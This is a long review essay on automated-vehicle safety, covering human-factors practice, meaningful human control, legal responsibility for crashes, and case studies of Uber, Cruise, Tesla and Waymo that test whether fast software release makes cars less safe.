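The 2023 study recommends including human-factors specialists in the teams, because a specialist who only hands over requirements will have little influence. Since specialists are scarce, they should also coach engineers to run their own experiments and give them checklists of common human limits, such as fatigue and distraction. Teams should record which experiment supports which design decision so that if an update changes how the steering assistance cancels, for example, they can see that the old mode confusion result no longer applies.

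The researchers presented these ideas to a workshop of 28 people, of whom about 17 answered each question. Of those, 72% agreed that developers must run human-factors experiments. On whether specialists should give teams questions instead of requirements, 40% were neutral and the rest were evenly split. Doubt about relying on questions seems justified for safety. A question such as "Will drivers notice that the assistance has stopped?" is a good start, but a team under pressure can answer it too generously unless someone has set a pass mark.

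*Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (Pir Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 13 professionals at 12 companies around the world. Interviewees generally supported giving someone clear responsibility for human-factors requirements. One company had hired a product owner (the person who sets a team's priorities) who spent half their time on user experience. Others preferred to spread the responsibility across the team. Interviewees were more divided on traceability, which means linking each requirement to its origin and its tests. Some companies kept careful records, one interviewee had no traceability, and two considered it useless for development.

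These studies record what professionals think helps, but they don't compare the safety of cars built by teams with and without human-factors experts. Many of the interviewees were also specialists who stood to benefit if their field gained influence. Still, the engineers at the workshop rated the proposed new role for specialists highly, while two of the specialists rated it very low.

#### Can fast iteration and human-centred work coexist?

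A team working in two-week design cycles can find out in an afternoon whether people understand an icon, and in a few days whether they notice that the steering assistance has stopped. Changes in habits take longer to appear. Some Volvo drivers seemed to grow more distracted only in their third and fourth weeks with Pilot Assist, so a study fitted into a two-week cycle would have missed the change.

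A company could run a longer study alongside several short development cycles and delay any release that depends on the study's result. The participants' cars would have to keep the same software throughout, or the study would measure a mixture of versions. Fast development and human-centred design therefore conflict mainly over the release date. A team can change a prototype every week with little risk, but if it changes customers' cars that often, it can't know how drivers will adapt to any one version.

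### How the process fails

CERTAIN, a research project funded by the European Union, is trying to make human-centred evaluation more consistent. It assesses the safety, trustworthiness, acceptance and comfort of automated vehicles. Its three test cases are complete journeys, unscheduled handovers and software updates. Software updates are a good choice because they can change vehicle behaviour that a driver has already learned to expect.

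Hentati and Moldovan (2026), in *Integrating Human-Centred Design Approach Into the Safety Assurance of CCAM Systems*, explain how the project chose its measures. CCAM stands for connected, cooperative and automated mobility. The project's partners suggested measures on virtual sticky notes, and human-factors experts refined the list in two meetings. The experts grouped the measures under five headings, including mode awareness and "automation surprise", which is when a car does something its driver did not expect. They linked automation surprise directly to all four qualities, but mode awareness directly only to safety. These links are expert judgements, and the paper does not define what score on each measure would be good enough.

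#### Asking users too late

CERTAIN's partners and experts chose these measures, and Hentati and colleagues list user interviews as a next step. The project is still under way, so users may still change its priorities. Late involvement can do more harm in industry. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that human-centred specialists often join a project after others have defined the requirements. By then they can improve a warning light, but reconsidering whether the driver should be supervising at all is expensive. One of the Chalmers interviewees complained that engineers sometimes treat human factors as putting up nice wallpaper.

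#### Testing the wrong people

Hentati and colleagues report that studies of vehicle interfaces rely mainly on young men. Some experiments on shared control also left out older people. Nobody in the Delft study or the H-Mode trial was over 36. CERTAIN tries to correct this with personas, which are profiles of imaginary users who differ in age, experience, culture and disability. Personas remind designers of people they might forget, but they can't reveal the problems a real 80-year-old would have in a test.

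Hentati and colleagues expect older drivers to need more time to react, but the meta-analysis of takeover studies found no consistent effect of age on response time. A team should therefore measure this with its own system. Experts such as the Dutch assessors distort results in a different way, because a car that works for people who keep checking their mirrors may not work for someone who bought it to stop paying attention.

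#### Measuring acceptance in place of safety

Acceptance is much easier to measure than safety because researchers can ask people about it. Merat and colleagues distinguish acceptability, what people think of a system before they use it, from acceptance, how they respond once it exists. They describe a survey of more than 18,000 people in 17 countries about Level 3 cars. People who expected to enjoy such a car were more inclined to use one, and intentions to use one were higher in countries with lower incomes and more road deaths. These findings can help a company plan where to sell cars, but they do not show whether buyers would take over driving in time. Few acceptance studies follow people who have actually used the technology.

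Hentati and Moldovan distinguish perceived safety, or how secure people feel, from objective safety, which they base on statistics such as accident rates. A prototype has no meaningful accident rate, so before release a team has to rely on substitutes such as reaction time and mode confusion. Satisfaction scores can be misleading as a substitute. Hentati and colleagues cite a study in which collision warnings that combined several signals improved drivers' reaction times and car-following, but the repetition could make the warnings less comfortable. A team that averaged comfort and safety into one score might remove a signal that improved safety. It should first set a pass mark for each safety measure, then use comfort and acceptance only to choose among the designs that pass.

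## Checking whether human control is real

A driver who supervises an automated car can usually brake at any moment, but that is little use if the driver is looking at a phone or believes the car will brake by itself. Meaningful human control is a standard for telling real control from a token role. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners wanted people to stay in control of decisions to use lethal force.

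### Tracking and tracing

The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined the term precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia who sees a good reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour, but is unable to act on it, lacks this control. When people act through a machine, the machine becomes part of the process and has to meet similar conditions.

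The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in a situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Checking this means asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but its software recognises pedestrians only near crossing markings. It would hit the same person 50 metres further on, so it is responding to the markings rather than the pedestrian. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background.

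The reasons that count can come from people outside the car. A car that refuses to speed for a late commuter can still meet the tracking condition, because it responds to the legislators' reasons for the speed limit. Changing the road can also help. If a vehicle cannot deal safely with cyclists, a separate lane keeps them apart.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In the simplest case, a drunk driver is too incapacitated to control the car, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

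Automation can split that understanding between people. For example, engineers may know that a car can't detect a stationary lorry at high speed but assume that the driver is responsible for avoiding it. The driver accepts this but thinks the car will brake. The engineers don't feel responsible and the driver doesn't know the car's limits, so nobody meets the condition, even though everyone is acting in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it. They want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to help assign blame afterwards.

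### Four questions for a reviewer

The two conditions are too abstract for an engineer to test. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derived four properties from them that are more practical. The Delft team, which included Abbink, the defender of shared steering, considers all four necessary but does not claim that they are sufficient. The table turns each property into a question and suggests evidence that could answer it.

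| Property | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral limits and stays within them | Where should the car not drive itself, even if it can, and what stops it? | A written list with reasons, and tests at each limit |
| People and software have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other | Does each side know what the other is doing and what it can't do? | Mode confusion rates, and how often the car misjudges the driver |
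| People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility | Could the person who would take the blame have prevented the harm in the time available? | Success rates of ordinary users in realistic failures |
| The system's actions link to people who know they are responsible | Can an investigator find the human decision behind an action, and did that person know it was theirs to make? | Vehicle logs, and design records with named decision-makers |

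The operational design domain covers where a system can work, and the first property extends it to cover where the system ought to work. For instance, a car shouldn't drive itself with a drunk person in the supervisor's seat, even if it is technically able to.

The third property has a simple order behind it:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and be responsible only for what they have authority over. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against making people scapegoats for whatever goes wrong outside the system's limits. They also note that a driver with final authority may become unable to use it because of inattention or fading skill.

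Under the fourth property, people who make a morally important decision, such as how long a car waits before warning its driver, should know at the time that they are responsible for its effects. An investigator should also be able to trace a crash back to that decision.

### A motorway driver and a driverless taxi

The evidence from earlier sections gives rough answers for two common cases:

| Question | Level 2 car on a motorway | Driverless taxi |
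|---|---|---|
| Limits | Often fails. Ford let drivers use its hands-free system at excessive speeds. | Mostly passes. The company chooses the area and can suspend service, but a Waymo still entered a closed motorway lane. |
| Compatible pictures | Fails for many drivers, who confuse modes or overestimate the car. | Partly passes. Remote staff see what the sensors capture, but a car may not recognise that it needs help. |
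| Ability and responsibility | Fails. The driver is responsible throughout but is often not watching. | Passes for passengers, who have no driving duties. Fails if a remote agent takes the blame for a company's staffing. |
| Links to people | Partly passes. Data show who pressed which pedal, but seldom why engineers chose a warning time. | Partly passes. Investigators traced one wrong answer to an agent in Michigan, but the public can't see who approved the rules for asking. |

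The motorway car fails most clearly on the third question. The brake and steering wheel always work, so the driver has full authority, but driver monitoring often fails to keep the driver attentive. Shared steering should do better. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, drivers who shared control reacted sooner when the automation failed.

By these four questions, a driverless taxi can be under more meaningful human control than a car with a driver. Managers who can ground a fleet within minutes may have more real control than a motorist answering a message. This is a problem for anyone who uses the standard to argue that every car needs a human decision-maker on board. But the taxi's advantage depends on the company accepting responsibility and keeping records that outsiders can inspect.

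### The Delft workshop

Specialists who work with these cars reached a similar view of Levels 2 and 3. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, summarise a workshop in Delft with 11 invited experts from universities, applied research, industry and government. The experts broadly agreed on several faults:

- Drivers misunderstand their duty to monitor, trust the car too much and sometimes don't know which mode it is in.
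- Manufacturers overstate what their systems can do.
- Driving tests still examine ordinary driving and don't prepare people to supervise automation.
- Cars rely on the driver as a backup but have too little backup of their own for a driver who fails to respond.
- Naming someone as liable does not settle who was really responsible, so the underlying problem may persist.

They also expected new kinds of crashes. For example, an automated car that rigidly follows every rule may surprise the human driver behind it and get hit from the rear. The public might not accept such crashes even if the total number of crashes fell.

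The experts called it unrealistic to expect a Level 3 driver to intervene when necessary. Calvert and Zgonnikov say that driver must stay vigilant at all times, but Level 3 does not require this. The criticism therefore applies better to the few seconds after a takeover request than to the rest of the journey.

Calvert and Zgonnikov's main proposals would replace one-off approval with continuing assessment. Drivers would have regular check-ins or performance-based evaluations that change as the software does. Training could come in modules, like professional refresher courses, with more time in simulators. The vehicle would need a safety certificate that covers software updates as well as hardware. They add that regulators can no longer assess drivers and vehicles separately.

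Continuing assessment would fit the evidence on habits, but an annual check would come too late, since some of the Volvo drivers became more distracted within a month. Most people would also behave well during the check. Data from the car could show how someone supervises the system in everyday driving, but collecting it would raise privacy problems, and drivers might learn to satisfy the measurement, as the Tesla volunteers did. The experts at the workshop did not rank their proposals or estimate their costs and benefits.

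### When a car may bend a traffic rule

Tracking is hardest when good reasons conflict. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The answers fell into 13 categories, including safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, emissions and local custom.

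The experts then watched a video of an automated car coming up behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The passenger has an important meeting to get to. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in view.

The experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Several others expected an impatient driver to take control and overtake. Most of the experts who said what the car *should* do favoured crossing the lines. They argued that a car following closely can frighten the cyclist, hold up traffic and tempt its own driver to intervene. The only expert who said it should stay behind was also the only specialist in the law on automated vehicles.

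Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews:

1. Safety always comes first.
2. If strict obedience to the law gets in the way of legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, the car should do what is practical, provided that safety is fully maintained.
3. Obeying the law remains the default, and the car may depart from it only within tight limits and for a more important reason.

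The second guideline depends on what "fully maintained" means. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and the cyclist 25 km/h. The car has to gain about 30 metres on the cyclist to pull out, pass and move back in, which takes 4.3 seconds. It covers 60 metres in that time, and so does an oncoming car at the same speed, so the software needs to detect at least 120 metres of empty road, plus a margin. Road authorities often paint double lines where drivers can't see that far, so an empty lane on camera is not enough.

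The decision also differs from a human driver's in scale, because software that misjudges the gap repeats the mistake throughout a fleet. It would be safer for legislators to write the exceptions, so that manufacturers don't have to decide which laws matter. One expert pointed out that British law already lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph in this situation. The interviews covered only experts' opinions of one video, and did not test whether cars that followed their advice would crash less.

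Suryana's doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), adds a layer to the car's software. The layer works alongside the existing planner and scores possible paths by how well they serve the reasons of each person affected.

The choice of manoeuvre can depend heavily on the scoring, as an invented example shows. Overtaking scores 0.9 for the passenger, 0.8 for the cyclist and 0.2 for the legislator, while staying behind scores 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Staying behind has the higher simple average, 0.67 to 0.63. If the delay grows and the passenger's score for staying behind falls to 0.1, overtaking has the higher average, 0.63 to 0.60. The engineer who sets the scores and weights has therefore decided how much delay justifies breaking the law. Writing the scores down at least makes that decision visible, which helps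 with tracing.

### Who takes the blame

A person who supervises an automated system can be blamed for faults they had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the fatal Uber test crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but not the company. The charge had a basis, but Uber had also chosen to rely on one person to stay vigilant for hours.

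#### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the blame for a 2019 crash between the driver and the manufacturer. On 25 April, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

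In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla owed $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation, exactly $42.57 million, was Tesla's 33% share of a $129 million loss. Most of the total was therefore punishment for Tesla's conduct.

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. After the verdict, it asked for a new trial or a much smaller award (Fortune, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

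In July 2026, 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had backed Tesla's appeal and asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict. Failing that, they want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, as they say Florida law requires. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million if the court tripled only Tesla's share of the compensation, but tripling the full $129 million would set it at $387 million, which is more than the current punitive award.

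The verdict shows that a court can look beyond the driver when assigning responsibility. It is weak evidence that courts do so reliably, because many similar cases against Tesla had ended in dismissal or settlement. It also came more than six years after the crash. Damages may push a manufacturer to improve its safeguards, but they do not make a driver who is already on the road more capable.

#### The British user-in-charge

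The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who is in a position to drive but is not driving while an authorised self-driving feature is on. That person generally commits no offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or drives dangerously. A company, known as the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The user-in-charge still has duties other than driving, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

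The protection covers only vehicles that can drive safely and legally without anyone watching them, ready to step in. A Level 2 car can't qualify, so a British driver in McGee's position would still be legally responsible as the driver. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car drives itself, which addresses one of the Delft experts' complaints.

This matches responsibility to ability much better than Level 2 does, but the handover is a weak point. The car can issue a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request, and the protection ends when the time allowed runs out. Drivers may need 15 seconds or more to regain their attention, so a ten-second limit could make a user-in-charge responsible for a scene they didn't yet understand. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in 2027, so courts have not yet tested it.

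### Objections to the standard

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count and how responsive a system must be. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) found an ambiguity in the account that needed resolving before designers could apply it. Suryana and colleagues follow Veluwenkamp in separating reasons that justify an action from the motives a person acts on. For example, impatience may motivate a commuter to cross a double line, but it may not justify doing so.

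The four questions reduce the vagueness but don't remove it. All four properties are matters of degree, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that how much is enough depends on the context. Two reviewers could agree that 90% of drivers respond in time and still disagree about whether that is enough. A regulator would have to set the threshold and defend it as a judgement about acceptable risk.

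Tracking is also difficult to measure. *CARE-Drive* (2026) proposes a test for AI models that interpret images and text. It checks whether a model's driving decisions respond in a systematic and understandable way to explicit human reasons. The test is a useful start, but a model that responds well to a stated reason may still fail to recognise that reason on the road.

Tracing is harder to measure because it concerns what people understand. Suryana's thesis concludes that simulator data can capture parts of tracking in particular events, but that tracing can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Two drivers may brake at the same moment, one because they understood the danger and the other because a noise startled them. Reviewers therefore need interviews and design records as well as driving data. One proposition accompanying the thesis is that nobody will ever hear a system described as "fully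 under meaningful human control".

The most serious objection is that a system could meet the standard and be less safe. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals. For example, a company's managers could know that their car crashes more often than human drivers, sign a record of the decision to sell it and accept the blame. The crashes would be easy to trace to those managers, but more people would die. Sharing control can also make a car less safe, though on a smaller scale, as De Winter's estimate for emergency steering suggests. A regulator should therefore set a separate minimum for safety and not let a good score for control make up for a bad crash record.

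A good crash record, however, doesn't show what the software is responding to. The classifier that detected snow gave correct answers until someone showed it a husky in winter. A taxi might likewise drive safely for millions of miles by relying on some feature of Phoenix that Boston lacks. Before a company relies on its record in a new city, it should have to show that its cars respond to what matters there, such as a cyclist half hidden by a snowbank.

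## Testing the claim that fast release makes unsafe systems

A company that has to gather such evidence before it enters each new city will grow more slowly than one that doesn't. Steven Shladover, the engineer who calculated how rarely human drivers crash, thinks this delay is unavoidable. He wrote in Scientific American that safe systems need "patience and meticulous attention to detail, both of which are incompatible with speed". He was criticising Tesla and Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi company, for bringing Silicon Valley's habit of "moving fast and breaking things" to public roads.

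### Why speed might matter

Fast release could be dangerous because it can leave too little time to test each version. Shladover's figure for American drivers is one injury crash per 61,000 hours. If a new version of driving software ran for three times as long, 183,000 hours, without an injury crash, its developer could be about 95% confident that it was no worse than those drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need six months to do this. A company that changed its software every month would never finish testing any version this way.

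Simulators and near misses can reveal faults sooner, but someone has to check that they predict what happens on the road. Enlarging the fleet to 3,000 cars would also shorten the test to six days, but expose many more people to any remaining faults. A test based on fatal crashes would take even that fleet almost a year because such crashes are so rare.

Fast release leaves less time to find faults, but that doesn't prove that any company has hurt people by hurrying. Proving this requires evidence that the company was under pressure to go faster, that it weakened or skipped a safeguard as a result, and that the safeguard would probably have prevented the harm. Crash investigators can inspect software and staffing records, so they usually learn more about missing safeguards than about why managers did without them.

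### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with a safety driver, whom Uber called an operator, behind the wheel. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

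| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

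Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If a collision was unavoidable after the delay, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. The system depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

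Uber had weakened several other safeguards:

- Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off during tests because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that it might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
- Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person.
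- A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the previous year, so managers knew about the problem.

The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. This is strong evidence that weak safeguards contributed to her death.

There is less evidence that Uber was hurrying. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the source of several contributing factors, but none of its findings mentions a deadline. Uber's explanation for switching to a single operator comes closest to showing schedule pressure. The company said that a new tablet had made it easier to record events, and that using one operator let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including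 Cruise, used two people. Uber accepted less supervision in exchange for more driving, which is what Shladover's argument predicts.

The Volvo's automatic braking is a more ambiguous example. After the crash, Uber changed its radar's frequency so that the Volvo's system and its own could run together. Switching the automatic braking off had presumably been quicker, but the board attributed that decision to technical complexity.

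At least one manager had warned of the danger. Gizmodo's *The Deadly Recklessness of the Self-Driving Car Industry* quotes an email that Robbie Miller, who worked in test operations, sent to seven executives five days before Herzberg died. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and called for a return to two operators. Five days left little time to reorganise a test programme, but the damage he described had begun weeks earlier.

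### Cruise in San Francisco

In Cruise's worst crash, on 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then drove forward again, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres).

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. According to the blogger Dan Luu's notes on the company's inquiry, the car could have gone as far as 100 feet, but it stopped early because a wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg, which the software registered as a failed speed sensor.

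An unhurried hazard analysis might have covered what the car would do with a person underneath it. But growing more slowly might not have exposed the fault, since this was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. A company that drives less without using the extra time to look for such faults will mostly encounter them later.

#### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a video of it for regulators, but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging in those meetings, and the company left it out of two written crash reports. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a September 2024 settlement, Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash.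 The company paid a $1.5 million penalty. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

Quinn Emanuel's *Report to the Boards of Directors of Cruise LLC* (2024), which Cruise commissioned, draws on interviews with 88 employees and contractors and a review of more than 200,000 documents. In the findings that Cruise published, the lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They found no evidence that anyone had set out to deceive officials. Managers had fixated on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi rather than the Nissan for the original crash. According to Fortune (2024), the lawyers still could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistants saw that evening.

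The inquiry can't confirm Shladover's view that Cruise put speed ahead of safety. Luu points out that the lawyers excluded the safety of the cars and the company's safety processes from their review. They mainly examined Cruise's statements after the injury, which cannot have caused it. Shladover also noted that Cruise, unlike its leading competitors, had no chief safety officer or effective safety management system. Cruise has since created the post. The earlier lack of a chief safety officer suggests that the company gave safety too little weight, but it doesn't suggest that haste caused this particular fault.

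Cruise's decision to keep its fleet running after the crash fits Shladover's account better. The next day, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive and chief operating officer said no. Cruise kept running driverless cars for three more weeks, until California stopped it. Keeping them on the road did not help the company grow. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Cruise cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24% of its employees that December.

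### Tesla's unfinished software

Uber and Cruise hired safety drivers to supervise the software they were testing, whereas Tesla sells unfinished software to customers, who supervise it themselves. In May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when a Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry. Stilgoe's *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* reports that Tesla's announcement of the death described Autopilot as being "in a public beta phase", meaning that Tesla was still testing it. Tesla gathers data from its customers' cars and uses it to improve the software on all of them.

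Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training, and the company could fire them for using a phone, whereas a Tesla customer gets instructions and warnings. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Autopilot was on for 37.5 minutes of Brown's last journey. Brown's hands were off the wheel for 37 of those minutes, and Brown touched it eight times in response to warnings.

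Plenty of evidence shows that Tesla wanted to move fast. In October 2016 it announced that its new cars had "full self-driving hardware", and Elon Musk said that one of them would drive from Los Angeles to New York without human input by the end of 2017. But Tesla missed that deadline, so the promise alone does not show that it released software early to fulfil it.

Lack of time is also a poor explanation for Tesla's missing safeguards. Shladover argued that simple changes could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and checked whether drivers were paying attention, and that Tesla refused to make them. Gizmodo quotes federal investigators who said that Tesla's engineers had considered, while developing Autopilot, that drivers might become distracted or fall asleep. Those investigators concluded that Tesla had dealt with the risk adequately, while the NTSB held the company partly to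 blame for Brown's crash. In either case, a company that considers a safeguard and declines to add it for years has chosen to leave it out. A slower release would have helped only if Tesla had decided to add the safeguards in the extra time.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. This is separate from its investigation of how the software performs in fog. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect. The findings would support Shladover's argument only if they also showed that Tesla released the software before completing tests that would have caught these errors.

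### What test drivers described

People who test automated cars can describe the pressure more directly. *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. The drivers supervised Level 3 and Level 4 cars on city streets and had to take over before anything went wrong.

The drivers felt they were carrying risks other people had created. The developers did not have to take part in road tests, so any fault they missed reached the driver. One driver almost hit an obstacle after a remote engineer said a problem was fixed. Another described a new version with "many strange problems" that the engineers could not explain. Drivers usually got only a rough idea of what an update had changed, and had to discover the car's new limits in traffic.

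Some companies asked drivers to wait longer before taking over, because engineers learn more if they can see how the car's mistake develops. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres in each extra second. Other companies told drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble. Chu and colleagues link the difference to whether a company gave priority to efficient testing and good data or to safety. Their finding comes closer than the Uber or Cruise findings to showing a company trade a safeguard for faster progress, and it also shows that companies doing similar work can make different choices.

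Chinese law also held drivers responsible for the software's traffic violations, and eight drivers said their companies would punish or even fire them for an accident. Two-thirds thought their company's rules on responsibility were unfair. One pointed out that drivers may be blamed for causing a crash if they take over just before it, or for failing to act if they don't.

These are personal accounts, mostly of near misses and worries. The researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts, and nine of the 26 had left their jobs. Almost all said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving, unlike the Uber operator and many of the Tesla and Volvo drivers in the field studies. The participants usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, which may have helped them stay attentive, but the researchers acknowledge that some may not have wanted to admit to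 lapses.

### Waymo and the school buses

If haste is the main problem, a careful company should do much better. Waymo is the usual example of a careful company, and it has the best public crash record, but it was less careful in its early years. According to a *New Yorker* account that Gizmodo quotes, Anthony Levandowski, who led Waymo in 2011 when it was still a Google project, altered the software so that a car could use forbidden routes. He took a colleague for a drive to defend the change. The car failed to make room for another vehicle joining the motorway. The other vehicle spun out of control, and the colleague needed several operations on a spinal injury. Waymo told Gizmodo that Levandowski's disregard for safety did not reflect its values.

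Waymo's current problem is that some of its cars have slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then driven past them. American drivers generally have to stop for these buses because children may be crossing. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. NHTSA began to investigate in October 2025. Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix by mid-November, and it announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December.

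On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

That does not necessarily mean the fix had no effect, because the period after it was longer. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 20 buses in the three months before a fix and 30 in the nine months after it. Most of the incidents come after the fix, but the monthly rate has halved. Still, halving the rate would not be enough, because a recall should remove the defect. Some of the actual incidents may also have had another cause, such as the remote agent in Michigan who wrongly told a Waymo that a bus had no active signals.

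The school bus violations show that a company with a good crash record can release a serious fault and then fail to repair it. A defender of Shladover could answer that Waymo is no longer moving slowly, since it reportedly plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 vehicles. Anyone testing the claim that fast release makes unsafe systems has to define "fast" before looking at the results, because no evidence could contradict the claim if Waymo were judged careful or hasty by how well its cars did.

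The result depends on how "fast release" is defined. Google took 11 years, from 2009 to 2020, to open a driverless service to the public. Cruise took eight years, from 2013 to 2021, to begin driverless rides, so by this measure it was only somewhat faster. A better measure might be how much testing each version of the software gets before public release, but companies rarely publish this.

### Repairing faults quickly

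Supporters of frequent updates reply that fast release also lets companies repair faults quickly. A company can send a correction to every car in its fleet, which nobody can do for human drivers. Uber re-created the Tempe crash in a simulation using software from September 2018, six months after Herzberg died. According to the NTSB, the simulated car identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles a month after the dragging.

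Neither company needed to keep its cars on public roads to make these repairs. Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and did not resume them until December. A company can therefore repair its system quickly and still release it slowly, provided it is willing to stop the cars while it works.

Musk has made a broader argument for releasing early. According to Issues in Science and Technology, he told a journalist that more than a million people die on the roads each year, and that Autopilot would have saved about half a million of them if everyone had it. For that to be true, a driver-assistance system designed for motorways would have to prevent about half of all road deaths, a total that includes pedestrians and people killed on other roads. The argument is much stronger for a driverless car with a proven safety record.

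Whether to rush a repair depends on the danger of the old fault and the chance of adding a new one. Suppose a fault injures one person a month, and a company can release a fix after one week of testing or after eight. Waiting the extra seven weeks would lead to about 1.6 more injuries. Now suppose the rushed version has a 20% chance of containing a new fault that longer testing would catch, and that the new fault would injure two people a month for three months. The expected number of injuries from rushing is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the company should release the fix early. If the chance of a new fault is 30%, that number rises to 1.8 and the company should wait.

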